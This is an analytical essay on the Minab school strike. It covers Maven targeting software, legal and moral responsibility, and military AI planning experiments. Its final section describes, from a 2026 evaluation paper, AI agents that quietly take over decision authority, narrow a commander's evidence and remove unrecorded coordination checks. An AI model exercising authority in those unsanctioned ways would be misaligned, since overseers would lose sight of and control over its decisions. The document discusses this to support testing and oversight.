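A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. On 7 March, Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. By then, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to CNN. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

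Leaders held off on a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. It had not begun by early July. CNN's sources said that this review and the investigation could have run at the same time. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, because the case needed a body outside CENTCOM and unconnected to the agencies involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work.

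The investigation could have stayed independent of the DIA and still shared its findings within the military. CENTCOM received the findings in April and, according to CNN's sources, let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. The official said the delay was due to the need to further examine failures that went back years. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls in Congress for publication. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

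### Changes to Maven and to target review

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, published in September 2026 and based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the system after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM also brought more publicly available information into targeting and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

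Palantir described the new functions as finding inconsistencies "that human review missed". Erfan interprets this as fixing exactly the gap that the investigators found. The later improvement suggests that such a check was technically possible and that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir had added it to the system before the war, though it does not prove that the earlier software was defective.

The use of public information is the most promising change. Maps, business listings and commercial satellite images can contradict a mistaken entry in the official database, providing the independent evidence that repeated reviews of the Minab file lacked. Maven still cannot correct the database, so the same error can recur in the next campaign if an analyst dismisses a flag or nobody amends the entry.

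People also have to investigate the flags. Suppose Maven marks 100 of 1,000 targets as doubtful and each takes an hour to investigate. That is 100 hours of work, or more than eight 12-hour shifts, to complete before the attack. Without enough staff, commanders have to postpone the doubtful strikes or bypass the flags, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. None of the published accounts of the changes mentions rebuilding CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, and two defence officials told Turse in July that staffing at the protection centre was still reduced.

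Staff may also now trust Maven even more. Before the war, some of them expected it to catch stale intelligence, though it was not built to. Now that it looks for such errors, they may reasonably check less, and any error it misses will be more likely to get through. CENTCOM could test this by mixing files on known schools and clinics with files on real bases, then counting how many of the schools and clinics the software and its users caught. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, extended the Pentagon's commitment to Maven with a letter that moved it towards becoming a permanent programme with its own funding.

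### Maven's first years in Somalia

American forces had used Maven in combat before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project and dates Maven's introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. The study also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. It remains unclear how closely the commander examined the detection before acting on it.

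Shabibi attempted a broader comparison for Somalia, where American forces had long conducted raids and drone strikes against the Islamist group Al Shabaab. The study compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before Maven's arrival with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

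| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

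The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 32 of the 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would still appear more than a fifth of the time. The figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians, but they are only weak evidence that it made each strike more dangerous.

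The rules for strikes had changed a few months earlier, which makes it even harder to establish whether Maven caused the increase. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that American forces no longer had to show a threat to the United States and could target anyone they judged to be a member of Al Shabaab. It also reports that the military had to coordinate less with intelligence agencies before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

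The timing points towards these orders. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation, 47 in 2018 and 24 in the first two months of 2019, according to SpaceWar. That is about 3.8 strikes a month from April to December 2017 and 3.9 a month in 2018, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. It tripled in early 2019, more than a year later. Maven may still have had a delayed effect. Manson reports that its first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, so they might have become useful only after improvement. Amnesty also counted strikes differently from Airwars, so their figures do not match exactly.

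The underlying counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is difficult to tell whose aircraft carried out an attack in Somalia because several forces operate there. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting rules can also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. This affects official totals most, but it also makes outside counts harder to confirm.

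A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. It would also record what the officer who approved each strike had looked at besides the machine's detection. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi (2026) concedes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the study, that without this information it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases.

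## Who can be held responsible for the Minab strike

The United States can be responsible for the Minab strike as a state even if no American committed a crime. Guilt of most serious crimes depends on what the accused knew, and someone who never examined the school's file knew very little about the school. Removing people who examine proposals from a decision chain therefore leaves fewer people whom a court could convict. Rules that penalise failing to check, above all the duty to verify targets, partly make up for this.

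### Four kinds of responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claim against it does not require identifying the officer who made the mistake. Kumar (2026), who works for Human Rights Watch, explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Kumar adds that the Pentagon has usually offered *ex gratia* payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing.

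A commander who orders an unlawful strike is criminally liable only if he had the state of mind the crime requires. American military prosecutors normally charge soldiers with ordinary offences, such as murder, rather than war crimes. Kumar quotes a retired military lawyer, Brian Cox, who thinks murder and manslaughter fit targeting decisions very badly. Congress has passed a war crimes statute, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, notes that the statute excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

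Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes by subordinates that he failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under his control were committing crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to stop them or report them for prosecution. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security applies this stricter test to commanders too, which understates their liability under the treaty.

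Both tests, however, require that a subordinate committed a crime. If each subordinate knew too little to be guilty and made an honest mistake, the superior cannot be held responsible under Article 28.

Disciplinary action requires less proof. Article 92 of the American military code makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but need not prove that the accused meant to hit a school. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge over Minab, though it covers only people in uniform, not civilian analysts or contractors. Superiors can also reprimand or remove an officer without a trial.

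### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

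How much checking is feasible depends on the time, information and staff available. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could do very little. At Minab the target was fixed, public satellite images showed how the building was used, and the attackers chose the date. According to Just Security, it is difficult to reconcile the use of data that were years out of date with a duty to do everything feasible.

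The answer also varies with rank. An officer preparing hundreds of files may be unable to order new images or postpone a strike, while the campaign's commander can do both. Kumar cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information in advance can extend to the highest levels of command.

The Pentagon's interpretation leaves more room for error. Under its Law of War Manual, people should decide in good faith on the information available to them, and poor military judgement is not by itself a violation. A 2023 revision strengthened a different rule, which presumes that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military. This presumption would protect very few buildings if an old database entry were enough to rebut it, though planners could argue that the official database did indicate a military site. Information on a public map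 surely counts as available too.

A planner who sincerely takes a school for a barracks, but skips a feasible check, has broken the duty to verify. That failure makes the strike unlawful without making it a war crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The legal position changes with what the person believed:

| State of mind | Violation of the law of war? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
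| Reasonably believed the site was military, after feasible checks | Not on the American view | No |
| Believed it was military, but neglected feasible checks | Yes | No |
| Knew of a serious risk that it was civilian, and went ahead without good reason | Yes | Disputed |
| Knew it was a working school | Yes | Yes |

The later missiles raise a separate question about precautions. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school compound, and that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first hit, which the second missile struck. The law requires constant care throughout an attack, not only when officers approve it. If officers could have seen the result of the first hit and held back the rest, they may have broken this duty even if their original mistake was excusable. If they launched all the missiles together with no chance to reassess, the fault would lie in the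 plan.

### Is recklessness enough?

A negligent person fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed, while a reckless person notices it and takes it without justification. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Kumar makes the case that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The Red Cross's study of customary law holds that people can commit war crimes either intentionally or recklessly. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a man who shells a town knowing that civilians will very probably die, though he doesn't want them to.

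However, the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and it defines the most obvious charge as "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. In American military law, "wilfully" also usually means deliberately. After an American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military accepted that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said that "war crimes" typically refers to intentional acts.

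Part of the disagreement is about which court would hear the case. The Yugoslav tribunal took the word "wilful" from Additional Protocol I, while the Rome Statute has its own general rule on intent. The same officer might therefore be guilty under customary law and still have a good defence before the International Criminal Court or an American court-martial. The narrower rule sensibly protects commanders, who must act on incomplete information, from prosecution for ordinary misjudgements. But because it covers only intentional attacks, it gives them little reason to find out what a building is when they are unsure.

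In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission sided with the broader view. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That means planners aimed at the building, though not necessarily that they knew children were in it.

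In law, "indiscriminate" attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so the term covers a missile aimed at a single building if that building is a working school. Recklessness is a more serious difficulty, because the mission attributed it to a country and a criminal court would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was reckless.

Published evidence about what individuals knew became stronger during 2026. In March, Just Security argued that a war crimes case was unlikely, assuming that nobody in the targeting chain had known the building was a school. It made an exception if commanders turned out to have received a specific warning. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence and approved strikes, including this one. Those warnings make recklessness more plausible, but they were apparently not about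 the school itself and do not show that any commander knew what the building was.

The size of the risk also depends on whether a court looks at one strike or the whole list. Suppose that 800 targets rest on old files and that one in 200 of those files lists a building that has since become civilian (both figures are invented). An officer who prepares a single file takes a 0.5% risk of targeting a civilian building. A commander who approves all 800 unchecked can expect to hit about four. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting none is less than 2%, so the commander can know that the list almost certainly contains a mistake without knowing which building is a school.

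Kumar suggests questions that would help investigators distinguish negligence from recklessness. Did anyone prepare a no-strike list for Minab? If so, was the school on it, and why did nobody consult it? If not, why did commanders attack on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran?

### What each participant knew and could have stopped

As far as the published accounts show, the analyst who noticed the playground markings in 2019 knew more about the site than anyone who later approved the strike, but is among the people least to blame, because the analyst recorded the change in the tool provided, which had no link to the target database. Colleagues who later reviewed the database entry and left it unchanged have a weaker excuse, but they worked under priorities that others had set. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China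 and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy. An agency that assigns few people to a subject accepts that some of its entries will go out of date.

The officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) who turned the entry into coordinates had a clearer duty, because they planned the attack. According to Just Security, under American doctrine they were supposed to use current data and consult all sources of intelligence rather than rely on an existing label. Checking a map would have revealed the error. How much blame they deserve depends on how many files each of them had to prepare, and on whether anyone had told them that the Maven software would catch outdated intelligence. They were probably negligent if they merely assumed that it would, but if a superior or trainer had told them so, much of the fault would lie with that person.

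A military lawyer advises at each level of the targeting process. A lawyer can ask for the date of a satellite image without knowing how to interpret it, and the date matters legally because a military objective must qualify "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security therefore excuses the lawyer too easily when it treats the mistake as a failure of the system, reasoning that a legal review based on the agency's label could not have revealed it. The lawyer could have objected if the file showed the date, but if the lawyer received only a summary without it, the legal check was nominal.

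On the published evidence, the commanders who bypassed the warnings bear the most responsibility. They had reason to know that the intelligence was old, and they had the authority to delay a strike on a fixed target until somebody checked it. They might have a defence if delay would have endangered their own forces, for example if ships at the base were about to attack. Nobody has publicly claimed that waiting to strike the school building would have created such a danger.

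Palantir, which makes Maven, neither planned nor decided on the attack in the ordinary sense of Article 57, so its position is closer to that of a manufacturer. It has denied responsibility for the underlying data, but it could still be at fault if it knew that users relied on Maven for something the software could not do. Just Security suggests that software may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". To judge Palantir, an investigator would need its sales material, its training courses and any user complaints from before the war.

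Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut the civilian-harm staff, had been warned publicly of the general danger. Kumar notes that retired military leaders expressed concern about the planned cuts in July 2025, seven months before the strike. Hegseth could have kept the posts or restored them before ordering forces to prepare for war. No public evidence shows that he knew about the school, and it is uncertain whether the staff he cut would have found it. A criminal charge would be hard to sustain on those facts, but Congress needs less proof to question him or judge the policy a failure.

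### Responsibility gaps, crumple zones and many hands

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which introduced the term, offers one explanation of why blame is hard to assign in cases like this. It starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have some control over what happens. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Neither of them then has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot properly be blamed either.

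Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers cannot control the choices of a machine they built to choose for itself, and the commander did not select those victims. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

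Neither argument fits Minab well. People wrote the mistaken entry, one person noticed the change, and anyone who works with old databases can predict that some entries will be wrong. Maven's failure to flag the entry was also predictable, because its makers had not yet added that check. Matthias's argument applies better to the Lavender system in Gaza, where an officer might be unable to find out why the software had marked a particular man. Even there, people chose the threshold and knew the list contained errors.

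In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes blame that belongs elsewhere, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which much of the blame went to operators who had struggled with confusing instruments. The proposed reprimand of the Patriot tactical director in 2003 fits her description closely.

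At Minab, a junior targeting officer is the most likely candidate for what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails. An inquiry could truthfully find that the officer failed to check the date of an image, and stop there. But Elish's concept applies only to people with limited control. An officer who had 20 minutes for the file and spent two would deserve some blame, while one who had only two minutes would deserve much less.

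Blame can also shift from people to the machine. Headlines that attribute the strike to AI direct anger at something that can't be disciplined, which may benefit everyone who handled the file. When officials call the strike a human error without naming anyone, the effect is much the same.

Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes "the problem of many hands", which arises in government decisions generally, whether or not machines are involved. So many officials contribute to a decision that it's hard to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person did, and blaming the whole organisation equally, because that ignores the differences between its members. He would ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses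 them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who should have known better.

Thompson's approach works best for Minab, partly because any reviewer can stop a proposal that needs everyone's approval. The targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander may each have been able to prevent the strike on their own, so none can say that their failure made no difference. Their shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total, so finding the commander at fault does not make a careless planner less at fault.

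The approach works less well when knowledge is divided among people in an organisation. The analyst knew that the site had changed but not that anyone would attack it. The commanders knew that many files were old but perhaps not what had changed at Minab. Together, these facts should have stopped the strike, but possibly no one person knew both. The state can be responsible for failing to connect them, while each individual has at least a partial excuse.

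### Does responsibility move to those who set the pace?

A common reply to the idea of a responsibility gap is that responsibility moves to the people who designed the process and set its speed. Kumar cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that "mistakes" in air strikes often come from identifiable and predictable failures in the system. If leaders can foresee a kind of error and choose a process that allows it, they are not excused because they didn't foresee the particular victims.

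To hold a leader responsible in this way, an investigator should establish that the leader had reason to know about the danger, could have changed the process, and would probably have prevented the harm by doing so. The people who set the timetable for the first day appear to meet all three conditions. They demanded more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours from a command whose files contained warnings about their age. A rule postponing strikes on all fixed targets with expired files would probably have spared the school until someone looked at it, and would have required no new technology.

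The staff cuts meet the first two conditions, but the third is uncertain because the error had also gone uncorrected when the teams were larger. Government auditors had described the deficiencies of the disconnected databases in 2020, so leaders under more than one president knew about them and could have paid for repairs. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years. That is fair, but it could easily become an excuse if every leader points to a predecessor.

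Moving responsibility upwards does not clear the people lower down. If a commander could always blame the timetable, nobody would have much reason to object to it. The defensible version of the reply holds the designers responsible too, and reduces the blame on subordinates only as far as the process took away their time, information or freedom to refuse.

It also leads mostly to political and administrative consequences rather than prison. Criminal law seldom punishes someone for running an office badly, and Article 28 again requires a crime by a subordinate. Even without proof that anyone wanted to harm children, an official can lose their post for designing a dangerous process, and a state can owe compensation.

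### Who had answered for the strike by late 2026

No criminal charge, court-martial or dismissal over the strike had become public by early December 2026. The military had appointed a general from outside the chain of command to find out what happened and recommend further action. Kumar says such an inquiry cannot by itself provide reparation or prosecute anyone. Earlier American inquiries into strikes, from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to a 2019 strike on Baghuz, Syria, examined compliance with the rules of engagement rather than possible war crimes. After the Kunduz strike, the military imposed only minor discipline.

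American leaders came close to admitting the facts without accepting responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In June President Donald Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

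Cohen also describes an earlier dismissal that may have discouraged a full review. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency found that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not destroyed Iran's capabilities, contrary to Trump's public claims. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source told CNN that senior leaders did not want a repeat of that episode after Minab. If this is right, the threat of dismissal did not prevent the mistake but did discourage people from examining it.

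Outside bodies have made findings and demands but imposed no penalty. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. The UN mission asked for information and meetings, but American officials did not reply. Its report records the state's responsibility but cannot compel payment or convict anyone. *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported on 6 December that a lawsuit had been filed.

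## Experiments with AI in headquarters staffs

Many of the people who might have caught the Minab error, from intelligence analysts to military lawyers, worked on headquarters staffs. Armed forces now hope that software will let such staffs do the same work with far fewer people. They cite experiments in which software planned faster than officers and sometimes made fewer mistakes. These experiments mostly measured how quickly machines produce plans and how many would work. They provide much less evidence about whether the officers who approve the plans notice the bad ones, which matters more for command compression.

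### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known figure for staff savings comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. The corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practise finding targets, getting approval to strike them and firing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

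Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doesn't explain how anyone arrived at these numbers. The paper draws on unattributed interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. It describes how the Army developed the software, and it doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. Performance could mean the time from finding a target to firing, the number of targets handled or the share that were correct.

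The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 may include people who supported the 2003 cell from outside, whereas the 20 were in the corps's cell. The corps also had outside support, from at least 21 and possibly as many as 70 companies that helped build its software.

The tasks also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy that was hiding and shooting back, while the corps worked in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. Time-critical targeting in 2003 relied heavily on aircraft, whereas the corps was mainly directing artillery and missiles. A later paper, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes planning air strikes as significantly more complex than Army targeting. Satellites and communications had also improved a great deal in two decades, so AI cannot account for the whole saving.

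The later paper repeats the comparison more firmly, stating that 20 people accomplished "targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". The change from "benefitted from" to "required" is a small example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

Even if both numbers are right, fewer than 1,980 people may have stopped examining targets. According to Probasco, staff without Maven collect data, match munitions and request permission by hand. Someone who copies coordinates between spreadsheets may occasionally spot a mistake, but their job isn't to judge whether the target is a barracks. If, for example, 100 of the 2,000 people examined targets for themselves and all of the 20 did, the staff would have shrunk by 99% but the number of examiners by 80%.

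Some evidence suggests that the smaller team still looked at the images, because soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. But Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, a team of 20 could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each if two people looked at it. A larger staff could take longer, but would give up part of the reduction in staff that made the system attractive.

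### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies write planning software on site, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try it in simulations. Each experiment covers a small part of the planning process.

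In the second experiment, in July 2025, the software had to find the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by DefenseScoop, a news site that watched part of the event, reports that battle managers received a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. One manager said the same process had taken about ten minutes without the software. Another said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

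Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in about eight seconds. By his figures, the software was about 120 times faster at producing a batch and 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time people took to use the recommendations, but neither official explained the difference. For an approver, a measure that includes this time is more useful.

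Claude also said that not all the machine's plans would have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Reviewers need more expertise to catch such errors than to catch absurd ones. They would also have many plans to check, since two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70% of one tool's recommendations in the experiment were valid before a proposed correction. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and checking all 6,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. In practice a battle manager would look only at the top of the ranked list, so the error rate among the first few recommendations, which the Air Force has not published, matters most.

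### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. The Air Force's own account is *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The task was to produce "courses of action", plans that combine weapons with the refuelling, intelligence, electronic warfare and other support they need. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

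The 97% is therefore the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% appears to describe the human operators as a group. Picking the best tool after the test makes software look better than it is. If seven tools each made 20 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being valid, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or more by luck. Such luck would not close the gap with 48%, but it is a reason to want the scores of the other six tools.

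Henley does not report how many people took part, how many plans they made or who decided which plans were valid. If the operators made only 25 plans and 12 were valid, their true rate of valid plans could be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. The judges should have marked the plans without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them, but the published account does not mention whether they did.

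In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put the human operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the operators forgot some of the material under pressure, while the best software retained it.

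The winning tool's makers had also cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing material and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, people would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed, and any count of the staff the software needs should include them.

These caveats weaken the comparison, but it still has some value. Real headquarters also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that stores every missile's range would be useful there. It is fairer to say that the best tool beat hurried people at a task most of them had not trained for. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

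A more basic limit is that a "valid" plan was one that would achieve its purpose, and the experiment apparently didn't test whether anyone should attack the target. A procurement notice published by BidNet Direct says the planning task begins after an earlier step has matched an effect with a weapon. The software then works out what else the attack needs. A plan to hit the school in Minab with two Tomahawks could have scored perfectly on such a test, because the missiles arrived where the planners had sent them.

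### Joining the tools together

The Air Force counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, one of which is writing a course of action. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97% of the time, and made independent errors that nobody caught, about 67% of plans would be free of error. A wrong choice in an early step may also affect all the later ones, and a person who sees only the finished plan will find the original mistake harder to locate.

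The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation ran three tools from different makers in sequence, and that the data were still being analyzed. The published evidence of speed comes mainly from one captain, who said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour and that with the software they completed five or six. If he meant in the same time, they averaged roughly ten minutes per task.

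People examined the machine's work in these experiments. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators at MASH as "expert evaluators" who looked for flaws in the software's logic while its developers sat behind them. In the third DASH experiment, a lieutenant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. An officer on the tenth night shift of a campaign has to get the plans out rather than evaluate the software, and nobody is waiting to hear about its mistakes.

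### Trials with language models

Language models had less impressive results in a small test from Brazil. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* describes a system that runs offline and looks up passages in military documents before it answers. The 2026 paper compares the system with four Brazilian air force analysts on ten questions about air force doctrine.

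| Participant | Correct answers, of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Software | 8 | 7.1 |

The software was about twice as fast as the quickest analyst and equally accurate, but three of the four people made no mistakes. It ran in a fast mode, although the paper describes the standard mode as essential for checking how the system reached its answers. Some of the speed may therefore have come from making the answers harder to review. Ten questions are too few to measure accuracy well, and the model, a small one from 2024, is far behind the best models of late 2026. The test also covered knowledge of doctrine rather than planning.

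A wargame offers a better view of judgement, though with older models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same teams. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the models' choices depended on which model was used and how the simulation was set up. The player discussions that the models simulated were shallow and showed little real disagreement.

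Newer models may argue better. But a staff is useful partly because its members disagree, so the finding still matters for anyone who hopes to replace one with several simulated officers.

### When software agents do the staff's work

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses what to look up and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Ohlund describes a similar aim for the Air Force's tools. He told DefenseScoop that a good staff officer prepares the information and packages the options for the general, and that "we want the computers to do that work".

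Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* how giving staff work to AI agents can also give them authority that nobody meant to hand over. They draw on an older description of command as who decides what, who communicates with whom and who knows what. Agents can change all three without anyone ordering the change. For example, an agent that chooses which sources to query makes part of the commander's decision, because it determines what evidence the commander will have.

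Suppose a commander asks an agent how to stop supplies from reaching an enemy unit. The agent searches drone footage and intercepted calls, but skips a liaison office that answers by telephone and knows that refugees use the supply road at night. It compares three ways to bomb the road, ranks them by chance of success, and leaves out the option of waiting for daylight. The commander can pick any of the three or none, but nobody on the staff decided that the liaison office didn't matter or that waiting wasn't worth considering, and no document records that the agent made those decisions.

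Human staff officers shape decisions in the same way, and some have done it to get the answer they wanted. But a commander usually knows the officers, can ask what they left out, and hears from others who consulted different sources. An agent could keep a list of the sources it searched and those it skipped, which would be more reliable than most officers' memories, though the commander would need someone with time to read it.

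Agents can also remove checks that no organisation chart shows. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the commander's own forces. Human planners working on these subjects had to talk to each other, which could expose such contradictions. In the imagined system, a coordinating agent combines the plans instead, so that check disappears, and an investigator would find no order removing it.

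Another example concerns a change of watch. An agent that maintains a picture of the ships in an area passes on both what its sensors observed and what it inferred, without marking which is which. The officer taking over receives a complete picture but cannot judge how reliable it is. A simple label on each item would distinguish the two, provided that the system had kept track of the difference.

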